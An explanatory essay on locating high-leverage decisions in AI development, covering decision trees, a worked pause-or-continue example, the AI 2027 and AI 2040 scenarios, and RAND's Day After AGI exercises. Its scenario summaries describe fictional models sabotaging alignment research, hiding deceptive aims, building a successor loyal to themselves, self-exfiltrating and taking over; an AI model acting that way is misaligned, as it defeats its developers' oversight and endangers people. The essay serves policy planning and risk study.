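# Locating high-leverage decision points in AI development scenarios

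## What makes a decision point high-leverage

A high-leverage decision point is a moment when one actor's choice could change the outcome of a long process far more than most choices do. In AI development, the main actors are the companies that build the most capable systems, known as labs, and the governments that regulate them. They decide whether to train a larger model, whether to release it, and whether to sell the chips it runs on. Most of these choices probably matter little in the long run. People who want AI development to go well have limited time and influence, so they try to work out in advance which choices matter most, using methods from decision analysis, forecasting, war-gaming and long-range planning.

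### Decisions, chance events and defaults

A trajectory is one possible course of AI development from now to an outcome, including what people do along the way. A decision point is a moment in a trajectory when an identifiable actor can choose between options that lead to different outcomes. For example, a chief executive who can delay a release by three months faces a decision point, but "humanity slows down" does not describe one, because no identifiable actor can make that choice. Chance events, such as a training run going better than expected or a rival announcing a breakthrough, also affect which way a trajectory goes, but the actor does not choose how they turn out. The default is what the actor would do at a decision point if nobody tried to change the choice.

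Decision theorists have never agreed on a definition of "decision", which Powell (2026) calls astonishing in *What is a decision?*. The best-known definition comes from the decision analyst Ronald Howard, who in 1966 described a decision as "an irrevocable allocation of resources" to separate commitments from mere plans. Many labs publish a frontier safety policy, which sets out what the lab will do when its models reach stated capabilities. By Howard's definition, a promise in such a policy to stop training is only a plan, and the lab decides only when it switches off the run and gives up the computing time. Powell objects that this definition excludes planning altogether. That seems fair, because adopting the policy is also a choice and may affect what the lab does when its models reach those capabilities.

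### Solving a tree backwards

The decision tree is the standard way to lay out choices and chance events together. Magee (1964) introduced it to business readers in *Decision Trees for Decision-Making*, using squares for decisions and circles for chance events, a convention that survives. The analyst marks the decision points and the options at each, marks the uncertainties and their possible results, and estimates the probabilities and payoffs. The analyst then compares the courses of action by working backward from the end of the tree, a step Magee called "rollback".

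Magee's main example is a chemical company choosing between a large plant for $3 million and a small one for $1.3 million. If it builds small and early demand is high, which has a 70% chance, it can expand two years later for another $2.2 million. Magee starts the calculation with that later choice, although the company may never face it. Over the remaining eight years, expanding has an expected value of $2,672,000 after its cost, $160,000 more than staying small. He therefore assumes that the company would expand, and replaces everything after that choice in the decision tree with the $2,672,000, which he calls its "position value". That leaves only the opening choice, where the large plant comes out at about $3.6 million and the small one at about $2.4 million, so the company should build large.

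Rollback starts with the last choices because the value of an early choice depends on what happens at later ones. It assumes that whoever makes the later choices will pick the best branch, which suits a single company better than it suits AI development. In an AI trajectory, a later choice may belong to a competitor or to a government under pressure, and the analyst then has to use what that actor would probably do.

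### The pause example

Suppose a lab finds signs that its best model may be misaligned, meaning that the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The lab puts the probability at 0.3. It can continue training and deploying the model, or it can temporarily pause both for this model only. On a scale from 0 to 100, continuing scores 100 if the model is aligned and 0 if it is misaligned. Pausing scores 80 if the model is aligned, because the delay loses some value, and 60 if it is misaligned, because the lab may not be able to fix everything.

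| Option | Model aligned (0.7) | Model misaligned (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Pause | 80 | 60 | 74 |

The expected value is the average of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Continuing has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70 and pausing has 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74, so pausing is slightly better. If p is the probability of misalignment, continuing is worth 100 − 100p and pausing 80 − 20p, so the advantage of pausing is 80p − 20. The two options are equal at p = 0.25, and below that the lab does better to continue.

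The margin is narrow even though the stakes are large. A pause gains 60 points if the model is misaligned and loses 20 if it is not. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.3 and 0.7, these come to a gain of 18 and a loss of 14, which nearly cancel. A colleague who looks at the same test results but puts the probability of misalignment at 0.2 would favour continuing by 4 points, and one who puts it at 0.5 would favour pausing by 20.

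This kind of disagreement is one part of what planners call deep uncertainty. RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study of very long-term planning, defines uncertainty as deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. In the pause example, people may dispute the effects of a pause (whether it lets the lab fix its AI model or merely lets a rival overtake the lab), the probabilities (whether 0.3 is right), and the values (whether a safe but delayed system deserves 80 points).

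Lempert later warned in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems* (2021) that when analysts forecast first and choose afterwards under such conditions, they tend to underestimate the uncertainty, rival analyses can end in gridlock, and misplaced precision can blind decision-makers to surprise. The numbers in the pause example are open to the criticism of misplaced precision, since they illustrate the reasoning and nobody has measured them.

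### A working formula for leverage

A large difference between options is not enough to make a decision point worth attention. The moment has to arise, and the actor has to be able to do the better thing. One way to write this down is:

**leverage = chance that the decision point arises × chance that the actor can carry out the better option × (expected value of the better option − expected value of the default)**

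The formula is an expository device. The field has no agreed measure of leverage, and the formula mainly helps people avoid arguing about one factor while forgetting the others. The chance of carrying out the better option is conditional on the decision point having arisen.

In the pause example, suppose the lab will continue by default. Suppose also that there is a 0.5 chance that the warning signs are discovered, and a 0.5 chance that the people who want to pause can get the board and the investors to agree. Leverage is then 0.5 × 0.5 × (74 − 70) = 1. If the lab would have paused anyway, the better option is the same as the default, so leverage is zero, however frightening the situation is.

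Another comparison, again with invented numbers, is between an emergency shutdown and a board meeting two years earlier. In the emergency, engineers discover that a model is copying itself out of the lab's computers, and somebody must decide whether to cut the power. Acting is worth 60 points more than hesitating. But perhaps only one trajectory in twenty contains such a moment with a human still able to act, and perhaps one attempt in five would succeed, which gives 0.05 × 0.2 × 60 = 0.6. The board meeting settles whether the head of safety may stop a training run without asking permission. This rule is worth only 3 points on average, since most runs never need stopping. But the meeting is very likely to happen (0.9), and the motion is likely to pass if somebody prepares it (0.8), which gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 3 = 2.16, more than three times the score of the emergency.

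Magee's chemical company shows a similar pattern. Suppose it takes the more cautious option at both choices by default, building a small plant and never expanding it. The small plant is then worth about $2.3 million, and building a large one instead gains about $1.3 million. Correcting the later choice by expanding the small plant gains $160,000, and the company faces that choice only if it has built small and demand has then been high.

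In the better ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, developers pause at the last minute, on their own, to solve alignment. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead writer, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that this was a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for.

The formula ignores the downsides of making an attempt, and it assumes that a failed attempt changes nothing, though a botched pause might make things worse. An analyst also cannot simply add up the scores of several decision points, because an early choice changes the odds at later ones. For example, if the board's new rule raised the chance of carrying out the pause from 0.5 to 0.9, the leverage of the pause decision would rise from 1 to 1.8, and part of that leverage would be due to the board meeting.

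### Things that matter and things somebody can choose

Many experts will say that the speed of technical progress or the difficulty of alignment will decide how AI turns out. These may well be the most important variables, but no single actor can set them. RAND's study lists "policy levers", which are near-term actions open to the decision-makers, separately from "exogenous uncertainties", which are factors outside their control that may still determine whether a strategy works. Confusing the two leads to advice that no one can act on, such as making sure alignment is easy.

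A claim that a moment has high leverage is incomplete unless it names the actor, because the same event can be one actor's choice and outside another's control. For example, a lab chooses whether to release its model, but everyone else has to treat the release as a chance event. Similarly, a trade ministry can change its government's restrictions on chip sales, while a foreign buyer has to accept them.

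Labs make most of the decisions about the models themselves. They decide when to start a training run, how large to make it, what to test, and when to stop. They also decide whether to use a new model inside the company before anyone outside has seen it. When a lab releases a model, it can offer access through a service that it can later withdraw, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. It cannot recall the weights once others have copied them. Misuse is also harder to prevent and trace for open-weight models, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026).

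Governments act mostly on the conditions under which labs work. They can require tests or reports before release, license large training runs, fund safety research, order a company to stop, and use export controls to limit which foreign buyers get advanced chips. Much of this power is still unused. IISD notes that only a small number of regulatory regimes have begun to turn risk-management practices into legal requirements. A government can also choose to propose or sign an agreement with another government, but it can't secure one alone, so the chance of carrying out the better option depends on what the other side does.

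### Early choices and late ones

Dull early choices can score well, which is a reason to act early, but early in a technology's life people do not know enough about its harms to justify controlling it, even though they still could. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes the other half of the dilemma: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was the car, as *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. By the time everybody could see the harm, whole economies depended on cars.

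In terms of the formula, an actor early on has a good chance of carrying out the better option but little idea which option that is. Later, the actor knows the difference in value but can do less about it. From much the same observation, Lempert, Popper and Bankes drew the hopeful conclusion that our influence may be greatest "precisely over those time scales where our gaze is most dim". That may be true, but influence is hard to use well when nobody knows how to direct it.

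The dilemma is more severe in some cases than in others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on several decades of experience, treats knowledge and control as conditions that can vary separately. When biologists began to splice DNA in the early 1970s, they knew very little about the danger. But control was strong, because the researchers were few and depended on public funding, and they could halt the work while experts assessed the risk. No catastrophe followed, though the article acknowledges that this may have been luck. It considers artificial intelligence a much harder case, along with nanotechnology and climate engineering. AI is so loosely defined, and its risks depend so much on how people use it, that both knowledge and control are weak.

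The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, calls a current version of this problem the "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. It also points out that policymakers who act too soon can entrench measures that do not work, a drawback that the story of the car leaves out. People may defend early rules and form habits around them, just as they do with technologies, so an early choice is not always easy to reverse.

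Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. On this view, a pause has an advantage over publishing a model's weights, because the lab can end a pause whenever it likes. Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some ability to predict, which Collingridge denied that anybody has early on. The objection is a good one, as the pause example shows. Pausing loses the lab 20 points whenever the model turns out to be aligned, and the lab should pause only if it puts the probability of misalignment above 0.25, so it has to estimate that probability. But Croy also thought that people know something about most technologies while they can still act on it, and a lab with a few worrying test results is in that position.

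### Points of no return

Waiting for better evidence makes sense only while people can still act on it. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that people who plan around AI risk tend to watch for the wrong date and should instead watch for the point of no return, when those trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it significantly. That day could come years before any AI system holds visible power. In one of his examples, a highly capable system is still confined to its lab, but nobody knows how to align it, other developers are about to build their own, and too little time remains to persuade them of the danger. In another, weaker systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In a third, there is no very capable AI, but persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly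 that labs and governments no longer take the risk seriously.

In all three cases, decision points still arise and the options still differ enormously in value, but the chance of carrying out the better one has fallen sharply. Kokotajlo added that influence might be lost over several years rather than in a day, and that the loss may already have begun.

A point of no return also depends on who is acting and with what means. A lab loses its last chance to withhold a model on the day it publishes the weights, while a government may still be able to restrict the large data centres that run it. A new law or a better technical tool can therefore move the date. The essay behind the online discussion *AI timelines and points of no return* proposes a "soft" version, reached when people could in theory switch the AI systems off but too little geopolitical will remains to do it. One participant objected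 that political will, though absent now, might appear later and then disappear again. If so, a soft point of no return is a period when leverage is close to zero, and an actor who has a plan ready when the will returns could still carry it out.

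## Finding candidate decisions in written scenarios and tabletop exercises

There are two common ways to list candidate decision points before estimating their leverage. A scenario writer describes one trajectory in detail and marks the places where an actor could have chosen differently. The organiser of a tabletop exercise, a discussion-based war game, assigns players the actors' roles, gives them a crisis, and notes what they argue about and what they wish they had.

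### How the authors wrote AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known trajectory of this kind. The group started from the present, wrote the first few months, then repeatedly asked what would happen next and wrote that until the story ended. They had no particular ending in mind, and they started over from scratch many times. Kokotajlo later told Lawfare that each step was the group's best guess at what would most likely happen next.

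In the ending they reached this way, called the race ending, AI systems kill everyone. The authors then wrote a second branch, the slowdown ending, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. It was harder to write, since they had to get from a bad situation to a good outcome. The race ending is therefore evidence of what the authors expected to happen, while the slowdown ending is evidence of what they could make plausible when they were trying to write a story in which humanity survives.

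Most of the story is about a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which uses its own AI models to speed up AI research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. By September 2027, OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human. Hundreds of thousands of copies work inside the company, where they also handle cybersecurity.

### The evidence and the vote

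An older model, Agent-3, finds that copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks when random noise is added to them. Noise should make a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 has been sabotaging the work. Tools that read a model's internal activity also show Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover when its task gives it no reason to. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, but together they alarm OpenBrain's safety team, who ask the company to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor, even if it is less capable.

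The company's leaders hesitate, and in October somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials to manage OpenBrain jointly. The worried researchers tell the committee that the project depends on a model that may be working against it. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive, and that slowing down would give away America's lead unless the government attacked the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive suggests a compromise of extra safety training and closer monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed.

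The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario, notes in its summary that the company and defence officials who make the decision would give up a lot of power by slowing down. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, a difference of two people's votes.

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the company, and Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most of the senior US government. In 2030, an AI system that the American and Chinese models agreed on releases biological weapons because people are in its way.

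After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 communicate. It brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who question isolated copies separately. The copies contradict each other, which exposes Agent-4's lies, and OpenBrain shuts it down. OpenBrain then trains Safer-1, a model that must reason in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up research twentyfold, compared with Agent-4's seventyfold, so OpenBrain loses its lead. The president makes up for this by closing the next five American AI projects and having them sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. By January 2028 the company has an aligned model. Its later successors obey the committee, which happens to use its power fairly well.

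The vote is the only choice for which the scenario includes two endings. A reader can find other candidate decisions by looking for people in the story who had a real alternative.

| When | Who chooses | What they do | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain's executives | Put research speed ahead of stronger security | Accept slower research to protect the model's weights |
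| Mid-2026 | China's leader | Begins merging the country's AI research into one project | Leave the companies to compete |
| By September 2027 | OpenBrain's executives | Hand cybersecurity to Agent-4 | Keep people or older models in charge of it |
| November 2027, race ending | The US president | Turns down China's offer of a pause treaty | Negotiate |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | The US and Chinese governments | Consider several deals and agree on none | Accept a mutual slowdown |

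The security decision affects the vote, even though it looks minor by comparison. China steals an OpenBrain model in early 2027, which helps explain why the American lead is so short when the committee meets. Better security in 2026 might have made the 2027 vote much easier to win. The last two rows show that China wants a mutual slowdown in both endings but never gets one.

### How much luck the good ending needs

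The slowdown ending depends on several lucky breaks. The researchers catch Agent-4, although Kokotajlo and colleagues think it "very plausible" that they would not. The heads of five rival companies agree to fold their projects into OpenBrain, bring no lawsuits, and accept token payments for their computers. A few members of the new leadership fantasise about taking over the world, but none of them tries. Researchers go from a lying model to an aligned one in about three months.

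Kokotajlo does not find that last step realistic. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he said that getting a mind that is smarter than its makers to share their values would obviously take more than three months, and probably more than a year.

Kokotajlo's warning against aiming for this ending also appears in the scenario, in an appendix headed "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation". Any estimate of the vote's leverage still has to account for the luck that ending requires. The vote is worth less than the whole difference between extinction and prosperity, because the expected value of slowing down also has to cover the cases in which the researchers find nothing or the rival companies sue. Suppose three things still have to go right after the vote, each has an even chance, and any failure is as bad as the race ending.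 If extinction scores 0 and the good ending 100, slowing down is worth 12.5. The committee also can't be certain that continuing would end in disaster, since none of its members knows in October that Agent-4 is misaligned.

After the scenario was published, its authors' forecasts moved later during 2025, towards the more conservative ones of FutureSearch, a forecasting group. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved theirs earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then estimated that reality was moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

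In the scenario, the committee votes thirty months after the publication date. If real events moved at that slower pace, the vote would fall between January and November 2028, during a US presidential campaign. The officials would face the same choice, but they might be a few months from leaving office, with voters watching.

### Plan A and the president's choice

AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), is about the deal that fails in both endings of *AI 2027*. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the US and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything, from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo calls the method "scenario scrutiny". The planner assumes that a policy goes ahead, writes out what would follow year by year, and looks for places where the plan fails. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed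 to the new scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that American leaders are assumed to make good choices, but everyone else has to behave believably, which includes trying to cheat.

The story turns on a choice that faces whoever wins the US presidential election of 2028. The authors set out five options, roughly in order of speed:

- **Plan D:** the companies keep racing as fast as they can.
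- **Plan C:** the US slows down by a few months for safety, using up part of its lead over China, which Kokotajlo puts at about six months.
- **Plan B:** the US does the same and also holds China back, with measures that range from strict export controls to sabotage or military strikes.
- **Plan A:** the US and China agree on a slow and cautious scale-up that each can verify.
- **Plan S:** they agree to shut AI development down.

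The president may also try to negotiate under Plans B, C and D. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in the short scenarios for these plans, the talks fail because the US will not let China check American compliance. This detail makes the decision point much more specific, because a deal with China depends on both governments, but the president alone can decide whether to offer Chinese inspectors access to American data centres.

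Even a willing president could not do this overnight. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two countries would need joint control over the supply of new AI chips, a shared record of where existing chips are, and data centres that both sides can audit. Controlling supply is the easiest part, because few companies design the chips and few factories can make them. The authors estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The monitoring technology for the data centres would take another one or two years to develop.

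Some high-leverage decisions therefore come well before the president's choice. For Plan A to be available early in 2029, somebody has to pay for the monitoring technology in 2027 or 2028. Chip smuggling matters for a similar reason. If the Chinese government had lost track of the chips smuggled into China, it could not prove that it was keeping to a deal, even if it wanted one. Kokotajlo therefore thinks the US should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

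### Whether China would agree

Kokotajlo doubts that China would take the deal today. He thinks its leaders probably do not worry much about losing control of AI and expect their position to improve with time. But more accidents might convince them of the danger, or they might conclude that America's advantage in computing power will keep them behind until superintelligence arrives. In the second case, a deal would appeal even to a leader who thought AI perfectly safe, because it would turn a race that China was losing into a tie.

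In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman finds the scenario's account of China's motives too simple. The Communist Party considers technological self-reliance essential to the security of its rule and also sees AI as a way to strengthen the state, so fear of being overtaken is not its only motive. Friedman thinks the scenario also oversimplifies American politics by having an alarmed president simply pick a strategy. That criticism seems right, but wise American leadership was a deliberate assumption. Oversimplifying China is more damaging because China was supposed to behave realistically.

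A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog suggested that China could have a less friendly reason to sign, which is to slow America down while running a secret project anyway. The group puts such a project's chance of winning at under 10% and concludes that it would not be worth trying. This doesn't quite answer the reader, since China could still gain from slowing America down even if its secret project never won.

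### Data centres and ideas

Another objection is that Plan A restricts data centres but not ideas. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers who can publish freely will probably find a learning algorithm efficient enough for superhuman AI to run on modest hardware. Inspecting large data centres would then achieve very little. The commenter wanted governments to treat advanced AI research as they treat military radar, with security clearances and criminal penalties for spreading results. Plan A instead requires companies to publish what happens in their research data centres, so that outsiders can spot dangerous work.

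One person replied that the objection was overstated because Plan A includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. Another thought a breakthrough on small machines was unlikely, since about 90% of such progress depends on large amounts of computing power. A defender of the plan accepted that secrecy would have some benefits but feared it would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety claims. A fourth person asked what would keep both governments in the deal if they learned of a very efficient algorithm, since each could then run it in secret.

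Kokotajlo gave a more general answer to 80,000 Hours. If a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, the largest labs could probably get there in a few months, so anyone who fears the hidden project should fear the present race even more. This is a good argument for wanting a deal soon, but it does not resolve the commenter's worry that a deal based on counting chips would not survive the discovery of an algorithm that makes such a small project possible.

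### Options the authors left out

Once the scenario was public, its authors and readers noticed options it had left out. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that one thing he might regret was that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation would be easier to pass and would make the deal more likely. He had come to agree with part of a critique by the researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than rivalry does.

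The president's five options do not include slowing American AI development alone and hoping that China follows, or a government takeover of the AI companies. Kokotajlo has since suggested a rule that would do the first. Labs would have to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, which now take perhaps half. He guessed that this would slow progress by 25–50%, and that it would slow China too, because Chinese labs copy so much from American ones. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that a takeover would be a very simple promise to make to voters who dislike the industry.

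These gaps are a reason to publish scenarios in detail, because readers would have found much less to criticize in a bare recommendation to cooperate with China. But the gaps also show how easily readers can mistake a flowchart for a complete list of choices. A president given this flowchart might never consider a domestic rule that needs no treaty.

### RAND's Day After exercises

In a written scenario the writers decide what everyone does, while in a tabletop exercise the players can surprise the organisers. RAND runs a series of tabletop exercises called Day After AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that can do all kinds of intellectual work as well as people can. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain that the US government will probably develop its policy on such systems in response to crises, because the systems'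 effects are too uncertain to legislate for them all beforehand. The exercises are meant to show what officials would want to have ready.

Each exercise lasts two hours and requires no preparation. Ten to sixteen players play the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players, who discuss what the crisis means and recommend a response. In the second turn, the situation changes, usually for the worse, and the players repeat the process and then review their first recommendations. Some groups also work out what could have prevented the crisis, which is called backcasting. RAND's analysts then search the notes for the judgements the players'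 decisions depended on, the capabilities the players wanted, and the plans they wished somebody had already written.

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take control of factories, and nobody knows their goals.

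The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, it was an act of war, and the US should move quickly to head off Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, the US would want a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system had gone rogue, the two countries would have to cooperate at once to lock down their networks. The US could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it in the same week, so a wrong guess would do serious harm. In every run, several players wanted the government to invest in tracing AI-enabled attacks quickly. The exercises showed that knowing who was responsible would change the decision, and information that would change a decision is the easiest kind to value.

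Players also looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

Players kept asking for things the government does not have. In every run they wanted to shut down the affected machines but doubted the government could. The machines belong to many different companies, some of the suppliers are foreign, and a compromised machine might not respond to a shutdown command. Some players therefore suggested building physical off switches into the machines in advance. Players in all four runs also thought it would help to have a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI before any crisis began.

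As with Plan A, people notice what is missing by imagining a crisis, but the candidate decision comes before the crisis, when a president can set up a back channel or a regulator can require off switches.

The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in quite a few of them, though not most, the US and China agree to shut AI down worldwide. By then it is usually too late, because a superintelligent AI has already gone rogue. If real governments behaved the same way, a shutdown would become politically possible at about the time it stopped working. People who favour a shutdown would have to look for ways to get an agreement earlier, instead of assuming that a big enough scare will produce one in time.

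### Where stories and games mislead

Written scenarios and tabletop exercises are good for finding missing options, facts or tools, but much worse for judging how much each one matters. Each format also tends to distort the list of candidate decisions in its own way.

Writing down the most likely continuation at every step produces an unlikely story, because the probabilities multiply. A story of ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the steps before it, has only about an 11% chance of coming true. This method also hides decision points. Suppose a minister has a one in ten chance of doing something that would greatly change the outcome. An author who follows the most likely path will leave that choice out, even though it might have the highest leverage in the trajectory, since the default is bad and a little persuasion could make a large difference. The Centre for Future Generations, which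 has also used scenarios to identify decision points for policymakers, reduces this problem by writing several scenarios with different assumptions and giving each more than one ending, though its writers still have to think of the endings.

A story also needs a climax. In *AI 2027*, the leaked memo and the 6–4 vote make a better scene than an argument over OpenBrain's security budget, and only the vote has a second ending. Anyone who assumes that the most dramatic scene is the most important decision is relying on the authors' sense of drama as much as on their knowledge of AI.

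The roles in a tabletop exercise determine many of the candidate decisions that players find. Everyone in the Robot Insurgency runs played a member of a US government committee, so they proposed actions for the US government. No one played the head of the lab that had built the agents, or a Chinese official deciding whether to answer the phone. The exercise also begins after an attack, so choices that would have prevented it come up only in backcasting, which some groups skip.

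The players were not a random sample either. Of the 50 people in the four runs, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations, and seven were current or former senior officials. The organisers looked for people who worked on AI policy, had an interest in it, or came from agencies it might affect. Four runs would be very few even with a random sample. A response that only half of all possible groups would give has a one in sixteen chance of appearing in all four. The organisers also made small changes to the scenario as they went along. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends across a larger number of runs before they judge which policies are best.

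RAND writes both turns in advance, so whatever the players recommend in the first turn, the AI agents turn out to be responsible and to have spread around the world. The exercise can therefore show which option players prefer and why, but not whether it works, and more runs with the same script would not change that.

RAND may let future players trace the attack quickly, or give them a version of the scenario with better-protected infrastructure. If it kept everything else the same, comparing these groups with the earlier ones would show whether the change affects what players choose. To find out whether the change would save lives in Los Angeles, RAND would also need a model of how such an attack spreads and how well each response contains it.

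## Testing choices across many simulated futures

An analyst with even a rough computer model of a crisis like the Robot Insurgency can test the same response in thousands of versions of that crisis. Robust decision making (RDM) uses such tests to look for policies that do acceptably well in most futures.

Lempert, one of the method's developers, presents it as an alternative to forecasting first and choosing afterwards. Analysts start with a proposed plan, look for conditions that would make it fail, and use what they find to improve it. People who disagree about how likely those conditions are may still agree on a plan that works under them.

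### How a study works

An RDM study starts with four lists: the uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control, the available policies, the relationships that connect actions to results, and the measures of success. For the lab that finds signs of misalignment in its best model, the uncertainties might include how long the model would take to fix and how many months behind a rival is. The policies might be to continue, to pause until the model is fixed, or to pause for six months at most. The relationships would include how fast the rival catches up during a pause. The measures might be the risk of catastrophe, the lab's remaining lead, and its revenue. The analyst keeps these measures separate because a regulator and an investor would weigh them differently.

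The analyst then picks a range for each uncertainty, such as 0 to 18 months for the fix, and has a computer draw many combinations of values from these ranges. Each combination is one simulated future. The computer runs every policy in every future, so three policies and 1,000 futures take 3,000 runs. Because the futures are the same for all the policies, none is tested on an easier set.

Next, the analyst sets a standard, such as a catastrophe risk below 1%, marks the futures in which a policy misses it, and looks for what those futures have in common. This often suggests a way to revise the policy. If pausing fails mainly when the rival is close behind, for example, the lab could try to get the rival to pause as well. The analyst then tests the revised policy in all the futures again, since it may fail in different ones. Finally, the decision-makers choose among the remaining policies,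 using a comparison of what each gains and gives up.

### Regret in the pause example

Analysts often compare policies by regret, the gap between how well a policy does in a given future and how well the best policy would have done there. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a climate study, expresses regret as the question "how much better could we have done?"

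The pause example has only two futures. If the model is aligned, a lab that paused scores 80 instead of 100, a regret of 20. If it is misaligned, a lab that continued scores 0 instead of 60, a regret of 60.

| Option | Regret if aligned | Regret if misaligned | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Pause | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Under min-max regret, a lab chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret, which here is pausing, whatever the probability of misalignment. Pausing has the higher expected value only if that probability is above 0.25. At 0.05, continuing has an expected value of 95 and pausing 79, so a lab that maximised expected value would continue.

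The disagreement comes from leaving out the probabilities, not from using regret. If p is the probability of misalignment, continuing has an average regret of 60p and pausing has an average regret of 20(1 − p). These are equal at p = 0.25, the same probability at which the expected values were equal.

Whether to leave the probabilities out depends on how good they are. A lab that had tested a hundred similar models would be foolish to ignore its record, but a lab whose own staff give estimates from 0.05 to 0.5 would lose much less by leaving the probabilities out. Analysts can also use probabilities for only some uncertainties, as the climate study does. It averages over the uncertain numbers within each model of the climate and the economy. But experts disagree on how likely each model structure is to be right, so the study compares policies across the structures by their worst regret. Allowing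 for that disagreement leads to faster cuts in emissions.

Regret also depends on which options people have thought of. Suppose an engineer finds a way to repair a misaligned model without a pause, and this would score 90. Pausing still scores 60 in the misaligned future, but its regret rises from 0 to 30.

### Finding the futures in which a plan fails

An analyst can compare two futures by reading a table, but comparing 1,000 takes a statistical search called scenario discovery. The analyst marks the simulated futures in which a policy fails, and an algorithm looks for a few conditions that most of them share. Those conditions then serve as a scenario that people can discuss. Unlike the events in *AI 2027*, this scenario is chosen because the policy fails in it, whether or not anyone expects it to happen.

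The most common algorithms for this are PRIM (the Patient Rule Induction Method) and CART (classification and regression tree). Suppose the lab's policy is to pause until the model is fixed, and that it fails in 200 of 1,000 futures (all the numbers here are invented). PRIM starts with a box that holds all 1,000 futures, of which 20% are failures, and then peels some away. For each variable, it tries removing a thin slice, say 5% of the futures, from the top or the bottom of the range, and it makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box. If the 50 futures with the quickest fixes contain no failures, removing them raises the share from 20% to 21%. PRIM then repeats this with the remaining 950, and so on.

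After many small cuts, the box might contain only futures in which the fix takes more than nine months and the rival is less than six months behind. If the ranges were 0 to 18 months for the fix and 0 to 12 for the rival, each condition removes half of the futures, which leaves 250. Suppose 160 of these are failures. Analysts judge the box by two percentages:

- Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box: 160 / 200 = 80%.
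- Density is the share of futures inside the box that are failures: 160 / 250 = 64%.

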